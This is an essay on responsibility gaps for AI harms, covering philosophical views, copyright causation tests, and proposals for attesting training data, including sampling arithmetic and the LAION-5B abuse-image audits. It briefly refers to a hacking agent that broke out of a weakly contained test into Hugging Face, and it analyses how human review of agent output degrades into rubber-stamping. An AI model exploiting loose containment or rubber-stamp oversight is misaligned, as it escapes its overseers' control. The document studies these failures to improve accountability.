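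Asking about control is useful in practice because an investigator can give a confident answer even when the evidence about individuals is too thin for blame. The investigator can judge whether OpenAI controlled its tests adequately by looking at the network settings and the monitor that the company left off. Deciding whether somebody at the company deserved blame requires establishing what that person understood in June.

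### Whether a machine could deserve the blame

Few people think that blaming the machine solves the problem, but some defend the idea. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes the objection that autonomous robots leave nobody to punish. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard denies that technology creates a gap, because he sees moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can include technological entities.

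Developers can retrain, restrict or withdraw a model that misbehaves, which may prevent a repeat. These steps amount to punishment in Sparrow's sense only if the model can suffer, and nobody has shown that a current model can. They also leave a victim with no one who can apologise sincerely.

Blaming the machine can also be convenient for its maker. Danaher cites a 2006 study in which people held a delivery robot more responsible the more autonomous it was, and less responsible if it explained what it was doing. He warns that manufacturers could build robots that attract blame the manufacturers deserve. An AIhub article about agents similarly warns that calling independent-seeming software a moral agent is a way of deflecting responsibility. Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions is a crude example.

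### Many people, each with an excuse

Companies and governments often cause harm through the small contributions of many people, none of whom did anything terrible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote about this *problem of many hands* in 1980, more than two decades before Matthias described a responsibility gap. In *Uncovering the gap* (2025), Joan Llorca Albareda argues that the supposedly new gap comes down either to this old problem or to the question of whether a group can be responsible as a group.

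The break-in at Hugging Face fits his argument, because different OpenAI staff saw different warnings and the leaders who most needed them did not have them all. Each of these people has a partial excuse that doesn't depend on how machine learning works. If contractors had been moving through the network instead of agents, the same people could have failed to pass on the same warnings.

It is less clear that the problem of many hands explains cases in which one person made all the decisions. For example, a hobbyist might collect data, train a small trading program and run it at home, and the program might do something she could not have foreseen. She relied on other people's software, but those people had no part in her decisions. If she took reasonable care, the responsibility gap Matthias described remains.

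If the problem is many hands, it matters whether a company itself can deserve blame. Porter and colleagues hold that an institution is a moral agent only insofar as its agency reduces to that of its members. On that view, blaming OpenAI means blaming some of its people to some degree, and if each deserves only a little, the total may be small. Someone who thinks a company is a moral agent in its own right can blame OpenAI for having no reliable way to pass on warnings, whatever its employees individually deserve. Blaming the company describes the failure better, but it may not satisfy the public. Danaher recalls that after the 2008 financial crisis, many people wanted individual bankers punished and were unhappy with fines on banks.

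Learning systems can make culpability gaps worse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that bureaucracies produced these gaps without any AI, but they think opaque software gives each person involved another honest reason for not having known.

### Whether a gap would matter

Some philosophers accept that responsibility gaps exist but see no reason for alarm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a 2016 argument by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who compare AI failures to bridge collapses. Bridges sometimes collapse though nobody is to blame, and society tolerates this if the engineers took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would tolerate blameless AI failures if the makers keep them as rare as technology allows and reduce both the total risk and the risk to each person affected.

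Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes we know what reasonable care means for AI. Engineers know what it means for a bridge, but nobody had settled it for AI. That objection was fair in 2021 and still is for much of what agents do, but the standard is now fairly clear for some parts of a pipeline. A curator of web images who never compares them with lists of known abuse material cannot plausibly claim that the standard of care is unknown, and nor can a laboratory that relies on one network setting to contain a hacking agent.

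Königs challenges the people he calls responsibility gap pessimists to say more precisely when gaps occur and to explain why a gap would be bad. He doubts that they have done either, and thinks that even if gaps do occur, we need not worry much. Danaher, who described the retribution gap, later argued in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some gaps are welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option fails somebody, as when a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who need it. Letting a machine make such a choice can spare people the burden.

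But managers may want the same relief from choices that are merely unpleasant, such as whom to dismiss or whose complaint to reject. A second objection, from Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, is that people who can escape blame have less reason to be careful. Liability without fault partly answers this objection, since it gives the company a reason to take care. But an employee who will never pay the damages may still care a good deal about being blamed, so the loss of individual blame could matter even in a company that always compensates its victims.

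### Taking responsibility without deserving blame

Kiener has proposed two ways to give victims something when nobody is at fault. One, in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, is for people to take responsibility by a speech act, much as they can give permission by saying so. He thinks they can do this after the harm has happened. They then take on *answerability*, a duty to explain and justify themselves, without becoming blameworthy.

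In a later paper, *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that many people are already answerable without volunteering to be. He borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. We do not blame the driver, but we would think badly of him if he shrugged and said that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener infers that a person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if they fulfilled the duty perfectly. The child's parents are entitled to hear what happened and what precautions the driver took, and "I did my best, but I failed" may be an adequate answer.

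If a self-driving lorry kills the child, the people who may meet this condition include the engineers who wrote its software, the team that tested it, the compliance officers, the designers of its display and whoever was using it. Kiener therefore thinks AI creates an abundance of responsibility, and that the difficulty is what to do with so many answerable people. The philosopher David Shoemaker does not accept Kiener's starting point. He holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, so he does not think the faultless driver is answerable for the accident.

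Lang and colleagues would also share responsibility widely. They imagine a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant but defers to software that has proved more accurate than he is. The software is wrong and the patient dies. They want the radiologist, the hospital, the programmers and the company to accept some responsibility voluntarily, though none of them is strictly to blame.

Kiener is persuasive about what the driver owes the family. But his proposal does not answer Matthias, whose gap concerns people who deserve blame, because Kiener's driver deserves none. It also suits organisations that would rather make a general apology than examine a decision. When a chief executive "takes full responsibility" for a leak, an inquiry into who set the filter may follow, or the statement may take its place, so a victim should ask for an explanation as well as an apology.

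Another proposal would hold the senior managers of a company that releases an autonomous machine responsible for what it does, whether or not they volunteered, as military commanders answer for their troops. Danaher illustrates the risk with Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general executed in 1946 for his troops' crimes in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he was allegedly unaware of them. A rule this strict would close the gap by punishing people who may not deserve it. A milder rule, under which managers were punished only if they should have known, would be fairer but would leave some harms with nobody to punish.

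### When people skipped a review and when no review was possible

Matthias writes that human supervision of a learning machine can be impossible "in principle or for economic reasons". These two cases deserve different treatment. Supervision is impossible in principle if the machine works too fast for anyone to follow, or uses information the operator cannot have. When supervision costs too much, somebody has compared its price with the risk, and they can deserve blame if they got that comparison badly wrong.

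Matthias describes software that diagnoses lung cancer in poor rural areas without an experienced pathologist, and remarks that if an expert could check every result, nobody would need the machine. That is a good defence of relying on unchecked results where the alternative is no diagnosis, but it would be a poor one for a city hospital that dismissed its pathologists to save money, if the software made more mistakes than they did.

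A company that could not review every item can still be to blame for missing a fault that a sample would probably have caught. Suppose a chatbot gives a million replies a day and a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each. Reading them all would take more than 1,000 people working eight hours a day, but one person could read a random 1,000. If a fault affects one reply in 500, the first day's sample has about an 86% chance of including a faulty reply. If it affects one in a million, the chance is about 0.1%. The company therefore has an excuse only for missing the rare fault, and only if no other check would have found it.

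The replies to Matthias divide accordingly:

| Reply | Somebody could have found the problem but did not check | No feasible check would have found it |
|---|---|---|
| Trace blame to the decision to use the system | Works if they had reason to expect such a problem | Works only if it was wrong to use the system at all |
| Ignorance excuses people only if it is not their fault | Works | Fails, because the ignorance really is an excuse |
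| It is only the problem of many hands | Helps explain why each person's share is small | Adds little, since one person in charge of everything would have the same excuse |
| A gap need not matter | Weak, because it would excuse carelessness | Strong if the benefits justify the risk and victims get compensation |
| People can answer for harm without deserving blame | Useful, but no substitute for blame | Works, and may be all that anyone can offer |

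Most of the so-called responsibility gaps in this field belong in the middle column. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research* warns that heavy reliance on research agents may leave no human clearly responsible when a paper contains fabricated information. But a scientist can read a paper and check whether its sources exist before submitting it, and she deserves blame if she doesn't. The case is harder when an agent runs thousands of experiments and makes a subtle error in one, because a competent scientist might miss it even after a careful reading.

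Fewer cases belong in the right-hand column than companies may suggest, but some do. A person may look carefully and still lack control, like the radiologist who deferred to better software. A model may also behave perfectly in every reasonable test and then harm somebody in response to a request that no one thought of. If using it was reasonable, Matthias is right that nobody deserves blame. The same is true when a bridge fails for a reason no engineer could have known.

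### Comparison with the volitional-conduct test

Under both the volitional-conduct test and the responsibility-gap argument, building or owning a machine is not enough to make somebody responsible for everything it does. Both can therefore help a company whose system did something that no employee saw.

The legal test and Matthias's argument differ in the next step. Under the legal test, a court looks for the party whose conduct was a close enough cause of the copy, whether or not that party knew the copy infringed or took care to avoid infringement. If the company's part was too remote, the court usually finds that the user caused the copy. Matthias looks for someone who had control and foresight. The user may lack them as much as the company does, and then by his argument nobody is responsible. A judge can normally find a cause because every copy has one, but a harm can happen without any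 wrongdoer.

Greater machine autonomy also pushes the tests toward opposite results. For Matthias and Sparrow, the more a system decides for itself, the weaker the case against its makers. In copyright, Justice Scalia asked who selects the content, and by that test the company is more likely to be the infringer when its model, rather than the user, picks the article. A company could therefore argue both that its model is too independent for anyone to blame the staff and that the model only carries out users' instructions, but it would be hard to sustain both claims about the same reply.

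These examples show that a case can pass one test and fail the other. The entries about the memorised passage and the factual question apply the older cases to situations where US courts have not settled the law.

| Case | Who made the copy | Who deserves blame |
|---|---|---|
| A developer checks its sources sensibly but downloads a page containing a stolen manuscript | The developer | Whoever posted it, and nobody at the developer |
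| Despite good tests and filters, a model adds a memorised passage to a reply on another subject | Probably the company | Perhaps nobody |
| Netcom goes on carrying Erlich's postings after a complaint, without opening them | Erlich | Possibly those at Netcom who chose not to look |
| A user asks a factual question and the reply repeats an article, and a court accepts that any question presses the button | The user | Not the user, who had no reason to expect it |
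| A user asks for the full text of a named article without permission | Probably the user | The user, if copying it was wrong |

The developer with the stolen manuscript can owe damages, unless fair use protects it, even though its staff did nothing that deserves criticism. The complaint could not make Netcom a direct infringer, but the first question in deciding whether its staff behaved badly is what they knew. Copyright infringement is also not always morally wrong, so a finding about who made a copy can never by itself settle whether anyone deserves blame.

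The widest version of Perplexity's argument is flawed because strict liability applies to users too. A user who asked a factual question would be a direct infringer, even though they neither controlled the copying nor could have foreseen it. Requiring the user to have chosen the particular work avoids that result. It also brings the legal test closer to the philosophers' conditions, since a person who picks a work and asks for a copy controls what the machine copies and knows what to expect.

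Kiener's idea of answerability is closer to the legal test than Matthias's conditions are. Like direct infringement, it requires causation but not fault. However, it recognizes many causes, whereas a court usually settles on one or a few, and it requires an explanation, whereas a court can award damages. Legally, Netcom did not make the copies of Erlich's postings. On Kiener's view, it could still have owed the copyright owners an explanation of why it had not opened the postings, if it had a duty to guard against such copying.

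## Deciding whether a person must vouch for training data

Advocates of attestation want somebody to vouch for the training data before a model reaches the public, so that nobody can offer the excuse that no one looked. Rules and proposals differ on what that person or company should have to state. Some require only *disclosure*, in which a company describes its data on a web page, whether or not anybody examined it. Others require a signed attestation that some claim about the data is true.

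Neither California nor the European Union yet requires anyone to attest that they reviewed training data, and a bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2026 would not require it either. The closest EU rule is in the AI Act, which provides for a declaration that a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, meets the Act's requirements, including those on data quality. A named person signs the declaration but need not have looked at any data.

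China has gone further, though through a 2024 technical standard for public chatbots rather than a statute. The standard calls for people to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, of which at least 96% must be acceptable. If a company does the assessment itself, at least three responsible managers sign the report. A sample of 4,000 would catch common problems but would almost certainly miss one as rare as the confirmed abuse images in LAION-5B.

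The main options differ in who makes the statement and in what a sceptic could do to test it.

| Statement | Who makes it | What it claims | How to check it | Penalty if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published description | The developer, without a signature | The kinds of data, their sources and how the developer processed them | Hardly possible without the data | Up to $2,500 per violation in California; up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover in the EU |
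| Report to a regulator | The developer, or a company that sells it data | Which datasets the developer used and how it filtered them | The regulator inspects the data | Not specified in the main proposal |
| Cryptographic fingerprint | Whoever holds the signing key | The dataset has not changed since the signing | Recalculate the fingerprint from the data | None of its own |
| Statement about particular items | The author or reviewer of those items | "I wrote this" or "I checked these" | Confirm the person's identity, qualifications and contract | Ordinary law on fraud and contracts, or professional discipline |
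| Officer's certificate | A named senior manager | The company examined the data in a stated way | Audit the records of the examination | Depends on the law, though lying to a US federal agency is already a crime |

### Descriptions that nobody signs

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 (Civil Code section 3111) has required developers to post documentation of their training data on their websites before offering Californians a generative AI system or a substantially modified version of one. The documentation covers the datasets' sources and owners, roughly how many items they contain, whether they include copyrighted works or personal information, and how the developer cleaned them. Goodwin, a law firm, notes that the law could apply to many businesses that adapt someone else's model, for instance by training it further on their own documents.

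Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* how legislators weakened the bill. An early version required "a description" of the datasets. After industry groups objected that this would expose trade secrets, legislators required only "a high-level summary" and let developers give the number of items as a range.

AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it and does not provide for audits. Shen and colleagues expect enforcement to come through California's Unfair Competition Law, the statute used in the two suits over OpenAI's breach. The attorney general could seek up to $2,500 per violation. A private plaintiff would have to show a financial loss from the failure to disclose, which is harder than showing a loss from the training itself. The plaintiff could then win only a court order or the return of money.

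xAI sued in 2025 to block the law. It called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that it also compels speech. The speech argument may matter in New York too. According to the New York State Assembly's *A06578 Summary*, developers there would also have to post a high-level summary of their datasets on their websites. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* lists the bill among those that lawmakers passed, and FastDemocracy's *A 6578* dates the Senate vote to 4 June 2026. In November Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed a different bill, which would have made AI companies warn users that answers may be inaccurate. As Campbell (2026) reports in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, she objected partly that it might violate constitutional protections for speech.

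The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they trained on. They must use a template from the European Commission's AI Office, which has separate fields for public datasets, private datasets, scraped pages, users' data and synthetic data, and for how the developer removed illegal content. The developer gives its name and contact details, but nobody signs the summary. The AI Office has had the power to enforce this rule since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025.

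### What outsiders can learn from the descriptions

Shen and colleagues identify three fallacies behind disclosure laws, each of which leaves a gap between the law and its purpose. The *specification gap* is that the law requires the wrong information. The woman who wrote the bicycle page may want to know whether a developer trained on it, and she can't learn that from a statement that the data include public websites. She would need what they call membership access, the ability to submit a document and find out whether it was in the training data. They found no current policy that requires it. Even a search of the data could miss her page if a model had rephrased it before training. Testing the finished model would not give her a reliable answer either, because a model may never repeat a page it learned from and can sometimes produce, word for word, a passage that was not in its training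 data.

The *enforcement gap* is the difficulty of checking whether a description of training data is true. Regulators have few AI experts, and developers have good reason to be vague. A developer that admits to training on copyrighted books could face damages of up to 60 times the maximum Californian penalty for one violation, for each work it wilfully infringed. US food labels, a common model for these laws, have the same problem. Government sampling in 1994 found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content.

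Shen and colleagues call the last problem the *impact gap*, because even an accurate description may change nothing. Most developers train on as much of the web as they can, so a customer who dislikes the practice has few alternatives. Companies can also change their wording instead of their practices. When US law began to require sesame on allergen labels, more foods listed it, since a maker risks less by declaring sesame than by omitting it.

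Google's description under AB 2013 is similar. One short statement covers its generative AI services from Search to YouTube and acknowledges that datasets "may include" copyrighted material. That acknowledgement could hardly be false, so a penalty for false statements would not improve it. OpenAI's description is also brief. Anthropic's is the most detailed and partly explains how the company acquired and processed data, but Shen and colleagues judge none of the three specific enough to protect personal data or copyright.

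The EU's template has led to fuller documents, at least from the developers that used it. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) turned the template into 242 checks, such as whether the provider had given a contact address. They scored each check as 1, 0.5 or 0 and gave more weight to important ones. Checks on clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness counted towards a transparency score, and checks on accessibility and comprehension counted towards a usefulness score.

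A January 2026 search for training data summaries found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. It found four from smaller developers, plus a document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that resembled the template but was not labeled as the official summary.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash, an open collaboration | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
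| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

In its document, Microsoft answered a question about public data by stating that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The middle of the ranking is less reliable than the ends. Blankvoort and colleagues describe the overall score as an average of the section scores, but averaging their published scores gives SmolLM3 about 70% for usefulness and Bielik about 83%, which would reverse their order. Apertus comes first and Phi-4 last with either calculation.

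More importantly, the evaluators could compare each document with the template but not with the data. Bria AI reports in its summary that it trained only on licensed material, so much of the template did not apply and the company had little to disclose. The summary would have received the same score if this claim were false. The search also took place more than six months before enforcement began, so larger developers may have published summaries since.

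### Handing the data to a regulator

A regulator with the data could test a developer's claims in ways that a reader of its website cannot. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) surveys 15 mechanisms for governing the data behind the most capable models. It focuses mainly on models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, not on copyright. Its reporting rule would require developers above a size threshold to disclose their training datasets, sources and filtering methods to a government auditor. Companies that sell training data would also have to report.

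Another of their rules would require developers to filter out dangerous material, with a government agency setting the criteria and auditors checking the filters. They also propose *canary tokens*, random strings that authors would place in hazardous documents and register with the authorities. Developers would have to search their data for these strings and remove any document containing one.

An auditor could not read trillions of tokens any more than the developer could, but could match images against lists of known abuse material, as Thiel's team did with LAION-5B, or search for a particular publisher's articles. A developer could cheat by handing over a cleaner dataset than the one the model was trained on. Hausenloy and colleagues point to *proof-of-training-data*, an emerging technique for verifying which data a developer used. They also warn that developers can generate synthetic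 data themselves, so an auditor would have no supplier's report to compare with the developer's.

They describe the reporting duty without naming anyone who would sign the report or any penalty for a false one. The duty would give the government much better evidence than a web page does, but it would not make any particular person answerable for the report.

### Signing a fingerprint of the dataset

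In *The Article 10 verification gap*, Henry, the founder of a company called Veraxis, objects that when an authority asks the provider of a high-risk system about its datasets, the authority receives a written declaration and cannot independently confirm any of it. He proposes a check that would not require handing over the data, in which providers would sign a *Merkle root*, a single short code calculated from the whole dataset.

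A program first turns each document into a hash. Unlike the perceptual hashes that helped to find abuse images in LAION-5B, this kind changes completely if one character changes. The program then hashes the hashes in pairs and repeats this until one remains. Adding, removing or altering any document changes that final hash. Because each round halves the number of hashes, the 18.71 billion documents in Marin's pool would need only 35 rounds. A developer could prove to the woman who wrote the bicycle page that her page was in the dataset by giving her 35 hashes, without showing her any other document.

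According to Henry, an authority could verify the signed root, a fingerprint computed from the dataset, in under a second without seeing the data. That check would confirm only who signed the root. To confirm that the root belongs to a particular dataset, somebody must recompute it from all the data. Even then, the signature does not support the written declaration's claims about quality, because a dataset full of stolen medical records has as valid a fingerprint as a clean one. Nor does it show that a model learned from that dataset. Shen and colleagues describe research that might supply this link, including cryptographic proofs that every training step used only data matching the fingerprint. They caution that such methods depend on exact matches, so a trivially edited copy of a page counts as a different document.

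A fingerprint is still useful in a dispute, because a developer that signed one before training cannot later substitute a cleaner dataset without somebody noticing. A false fingerprint carries no separate penalty, but under the EU AI Act a company that gives a national authority misleading information in reply to a request can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover.

### Vouching for particular items

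A dataset's contributors and reviewers know their own part better than the developer does, though they know less about the whole. A 2026 proposal for "attestation objects" uses that knowledge. Each object is a signed record of who did what, what the evidence is, and who verified it. One doctor might attest that she wrote a textbook chapter and agreed to its use in training, and another that he reviewed 100 of the model's answers. Other records would link an answer to the model that wrote it, and an app to the model that helped build it, so a buyer could trace the app back to the doctors.

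A person can honestly sign such a statement because it covers only their own work. Signing is practical for small collections. At five minutes per example, one reviewer could check 10,000 training examples in about 830 hours, or five months of full-time work. It isn't practical for web-scale data because someone who writes a web page usually doesn't know that a crawler has collected it.

The documentation that curators now write voluntarily reflects this difference. *TEDI* (Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues, 2025) applied 143 indicators to the documentation of 114 datasets that include human voices. Only a few datasets documented consent, privacy and harmful content. Curators who collected recordings directly from people or through crowdsourcing were more likely to cover these topics than those who scraped them. The indicators record what curators wrote, which doesn't prove that anyone consented.

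Records about single items could also mislead buyers. A company might advertise the 500 doctors who vouched for their chapters even though those chapters made up only a thousandth of the training data. An auditor could catch this only by comparing the records with the whole dataset. Buyers would also have to trust whoever checks the doctors' credentials, and detailed public records could expose contributors who would rather stay private.

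### What a manager could honestly certify

The strictest kind of rule would require a senior manager to sign for the whole dataset, much as chief executives of US listed companies certify their accounts. The wording of the certificate would matter. No manager could truthfully certify that people had read all 15 trillion tokens in FineWeb, but a certificate that staff had "examined" the data would be true even if they had read only ten documents.

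Suppose staff read 1,000 random documents from the 18.71 billion in Marin's pool and found nothing wrong. They could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the documents had the problem they were looking for, but that could still be as many as about 56 million documents. An honest certificate would therefore have to name the checks, the number of items people read, what they found and what the company did about it. It should also include the dataset's fingerprint, so that nobody could apply the certificate to a different version. The manager would sign that the checks took place and that she knew of no serious unresolved problem.

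An auditor could test that claim by rerunning the checks and interviewing the staff. If the certificate went to a US federal agency, a knowingly false one could already bring up to five years in prison. If the company only posted it on its website, the main risk would be a legal claim for deceiving customers.

### The case for a named signatory

Requiring a signature would help with the problem of many hands, because a manager who must sign has a reason to ask what others know, including the engineer who set the filters and the colleague who noticed something odd. A manager certifying LAION-5B, for instance, would have had to decide whether the "no guarantee" remark in LAION's chat channel was consistent with the certificate.

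Asking about training data also creates knowledge, so a manager who hears of a problem and signs anyway can no longer plead ignorance. A manager who believes a problem is highly probable and tells staff not to report it to her before she signs comes close to meeting the definition of wilful blindness. If every large developer had to search its data for abuse images, rivals could no longer avoid the reporting duties that a careful company takes on by searching.

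The strongest argument for requiring a person to certify the data is that a false certificate is easier to prove than knowledge of illegal images in files that nobody opened. A prosecutor would need to show only that the manager who signed the certificate knew the check had not taken place, so the fact that nobody looked would be evidence against that manager.

### Cost, exclusion and empty wording

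A large company can easily read a sample of its training data. The average document in Marin's pool has about 1,350 tokens, so one person could read 4,000 of them in about seven weeks. Software can match images against lists of known abuse material once the company has access to the lists. Establishing who owns each document takes far more work, because a reader can seldom tell from a page whether the person who posted it had the right to do so. Goodwin warns that developers who rely on other people's datasets, as Marin's do, may find it infeasible to verify licences or check whether the data include personal information.

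The evidence is mixed on whether such duties would drive out small developers. In January 2026, smaller and open projects were publishing EU summaries, while Blankvoort and colleagues found none from the six best-known developers. But signing under threat of prosecution is much more daunting than filling in a form, and a volunteer curator might reasonably stop publishing instead. That would also hurt oversight, since Thiel could find abuse images in LAION-5B, and Hong and colleagues could find private documents in CommonPool, only because both datasets were public.

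Hausenloy and colleagues would spare small companies by applying their reporting rule only above a spending threshold. A threshold on spending for model training would exempt a curator like LAION, but a large developer using its data would still have to report. If that developer also had to certify the data, it might demand a signed guarantee from the curator, which would put the burden back on the curator's volunteers. A law could prevent this by requiring the developer to check the data itself.

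Lawyers would probably try to make any certificate as safe as possible to sign. A statement that "to the best of my knowledge, the company followed appropriate procedures" is almost impossible to disprove. Requirements can also be weakened before a bill passes, as when AB 2013 went from requiring a description to requiring a high-level summary. A law could instead name the required checks and a minimum sample, which would make a false statement easier to identify. But companies might do nothing beyond the list, and it would need regular updating as pipelines change.

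A company might also give the form to a junior data manager who could neither delay the release nor pay for better checks. She would become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system she did not control. Requiring a signature from someone who could stop the release would reduce that risk, but that person would be further from the data and more dependent on what the staff reported.

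## Checking whether a required signature would work

A certificate for training data is useful only if the signer could have found out whether it was true. For a dataset of billions of items, whether they could depends mostly on how rare the problem is.

### How many items a reviewer has to see

Suppose a fraction *p* of the items are bad, and a reviewer looks at *n* items picked at random. Each item is clean with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A reviewer who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad item has to bring that chance down to 0.05, which requires

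*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and when *p* is small the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so *n* is about 3/*p*. To catch a problem that affects one item in 1,000, the reviewer needs to check about 3,000 items. The 4,000 items in China's standard for chatbots are enough to catch a problem that affects one item in 1,300.

LAION-5B, the image dataset in which Stanford researchers found child abuse material, had 5.85 billion entries. The table applies the rule to the different counts of abuse images, assuming a reviewer spends five seconds on each image and works 2,000 hours a year.

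| What the reviewer hopes to find | Rate | Images to view | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the 3,226 entries the audit suspected | 1 in 1.8 million | 5.4 million | 3.8 years |
| One of the 2,236 links LAION later removed | 1 in 2.6 million | 7.8 million | 5.5 years |
| One of the 1,008 entries outside bodies confirmed | 1 in 5.8 million | 17.4 million | 12 years |
| All of them | | 5.85 billion | 4,060 years |

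A large company could afford four or even twelve years of one person's time. But a sample of 5.4 million images would contain, on average, only about three of the 3,226 suspected entries. Finding them would show the signer that the dataset had a problem, but nearly all the suspected entries would remain. The rule also assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad item. A reviewer who misses half of them needs to check twice as many images.

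A reviewer can do much better by looking where the problem is likely to be. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that the Stanford team examined more than 32 million entries, a small part of the dataset. If all the suspected entries were in that part, the rate there was about one in 10,000, and a random sample of 30,000 images from it would probably have included at least one. Reviewing that sample is about a week's work. The team's choice of where to look was sound, because when LAION later matched the whole dataset against lists of known images, the overwhelming majority of matches had scored above 0.99 out of 1 on LAION's own classifier for unsafe content.

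This method is a thought experiment for abuse images, since most US institutions cannot legally look at them, but it is practical for other problems. For example, a company could have staff read the documents that software rates most likely to be medical records. A certificate that reported this search would describe the data better than one that mentioned only a random sample.

### What automated matching adds and misses

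Software can compare every item, which no reviewer can do. For its 2024 recheck, LAION obtained 16.2 million hashes of known images and web addresses from two child-protection organisations, and another list from Thiel. In early 2023, it had computed hashes of the images in LAION-5B to stop anyone from swapping the pictures behind its links. It compared the lists with these hashes, so nobody had to open a link or see a picture.

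The results varied enormously between lists:

| Source of the list | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation (UK) | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

The total is 2,236 because some links matched more than one list. LAION already had a partnership with the Internet Watch Foundation before the Stanford report. If it had used only the foundation's list, a manager could have truthfully certified that staff had checked every entry against a recognised list and removed all the matches, even though more than 2,200 suspect links remained in the dataset. A certificate therefore has to name the lists, and someone has to know whether they are the right ones.

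LAION's hashes also matched only exact copies, so they would have missed a resized copy of a known image, which the Stanford team's perceptual hashes could catch. LAION treats 2,236 as an upper limit on the links to known material, which is reasonable, since many of the links were probably dead. But its conclusion that the true total is no larger is unjustified, because a list of known images can't be used to count unknown ones.

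Many problems have no hash list. During the same recheck, the campaign group Human Rights Watch gave LAION 399 links to pictures that might reveal private information about children. None of the pictures was illegal, so no hash list covered them. The group's researcher had found them by looking through the images, and the group says she reviewed fewer than 0.0001% of them, or under 6,000. LAION could confirm the problem for only some of the links, but it removed every one that matched. A person reading a small, well-chosen part of the data can find a kind of problem that nobody had thought to match for.

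### When approvals arrive faster than anyone can check them

A signer who could check one item properly may still fail if hundreds more are waiting. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) models this for software companies where AI agents write code, automatic tests run on it, and a human reviewer approves each change.

*G* is the rate at which decisions need approval, and *H* is the rate at which a person can meaningfully verify them. A person has *authority* over a decision if the organisation recognises them as the one who makes it. They have *capacity* if, in the time available, they can understand the decision and how it might go wrong well enough to take responsibility for it. A *responsibility vacuum* exists when a decision takes effect and nobody has both authority and capacity for it.

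Suppose a reviewer needs 12 minutes to understand a change, so her capacity *H* is 40 changes in an eight-hour day. If agents produce 400 a day, she has 72 seconds for each. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that once the agents' output *G* exceeds *H* by some factor τ, the reviewer no longer has time to reconstruct what a change does and relies instead on signs such as a green tick from the automatic tests. They call this *ritual review*. An approval based on the tick leaves the same log entry as one based on careful reading.

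The argument depends on five conditions: the rate of decisions can outgrow any fixed capacity to check them, each approval requires a recorded human action, nobody owns whole batches of decisions, the organisation values speed over depth, and authority applies to individual decisions. Romanchuk and Bondar limit the argument to decisions that are irreversible or have serious consequences if wrong, such as deploying code or making a payment.

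Romanchuk and Bondar support their conclusion with argument alone. They state that τ needs no calibration and that the conclusion needs no empirical validation, and their examples are schematic. In one respect the conclusion is almost true by definition, since for any fixed *H* somebody can always imagine a larger *G*. The model gives a company no way to tell whether it has passed the threshold. Romanchuk and Bondar also assume that understanding collapses at a threshold instead of fading gradually. Records of 400 GitHub reviewers show that they scrutinised agents' code less as they gained experience, which fits the model but would fit a gradual decline equally well.

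*H* also depends on the question the reviewer has to answer, so narrowing the question can restore capacity without slowing the pipeline. LoopNet's employee could check hundreds of property photographs a day because he looked only for a copyright notice or a picture of the wrong subject. If he had been required to certify that the broker owned the rights, he could not have kept up, and without the contracts his signature would have been worthless even at one photograph a day.

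Romanchuk and Bondar claim that adding automatic tests makes the problem worse. More tests give the reviewer more green ticks but no more time, so she reads the code less often and eventually loses the habit. That is plausible for code, where a person who reads a change can notice that it does the wrong thing. It is much less plausible for abuse images in a web-scale dataset, where matching found over 2,000 suspect links and a reviewer checking random samples would have needed years to find one. The risk there is that a signer assumes a clean result covers more than the software tested, as a manager who relied on the list with 18 matches would have done.

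Romanchuk and Bondar describe three options, each with a drawback. An organisation can slow the agents down, make somebody responsible for whole batches or systems, or let the system decide and accept liability for the results. A dataset certificate is an example of the second option, because one person signs once for billions of items. Nobody could have capacity for each item, but a manager could spend a few weeks learning where the data came from, what the filters do and how they tend to fail. She could then have capacity, as Romanchuk and Bondar define it, for the decision to release the dataset.

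### Company accounts and foreclosure papers

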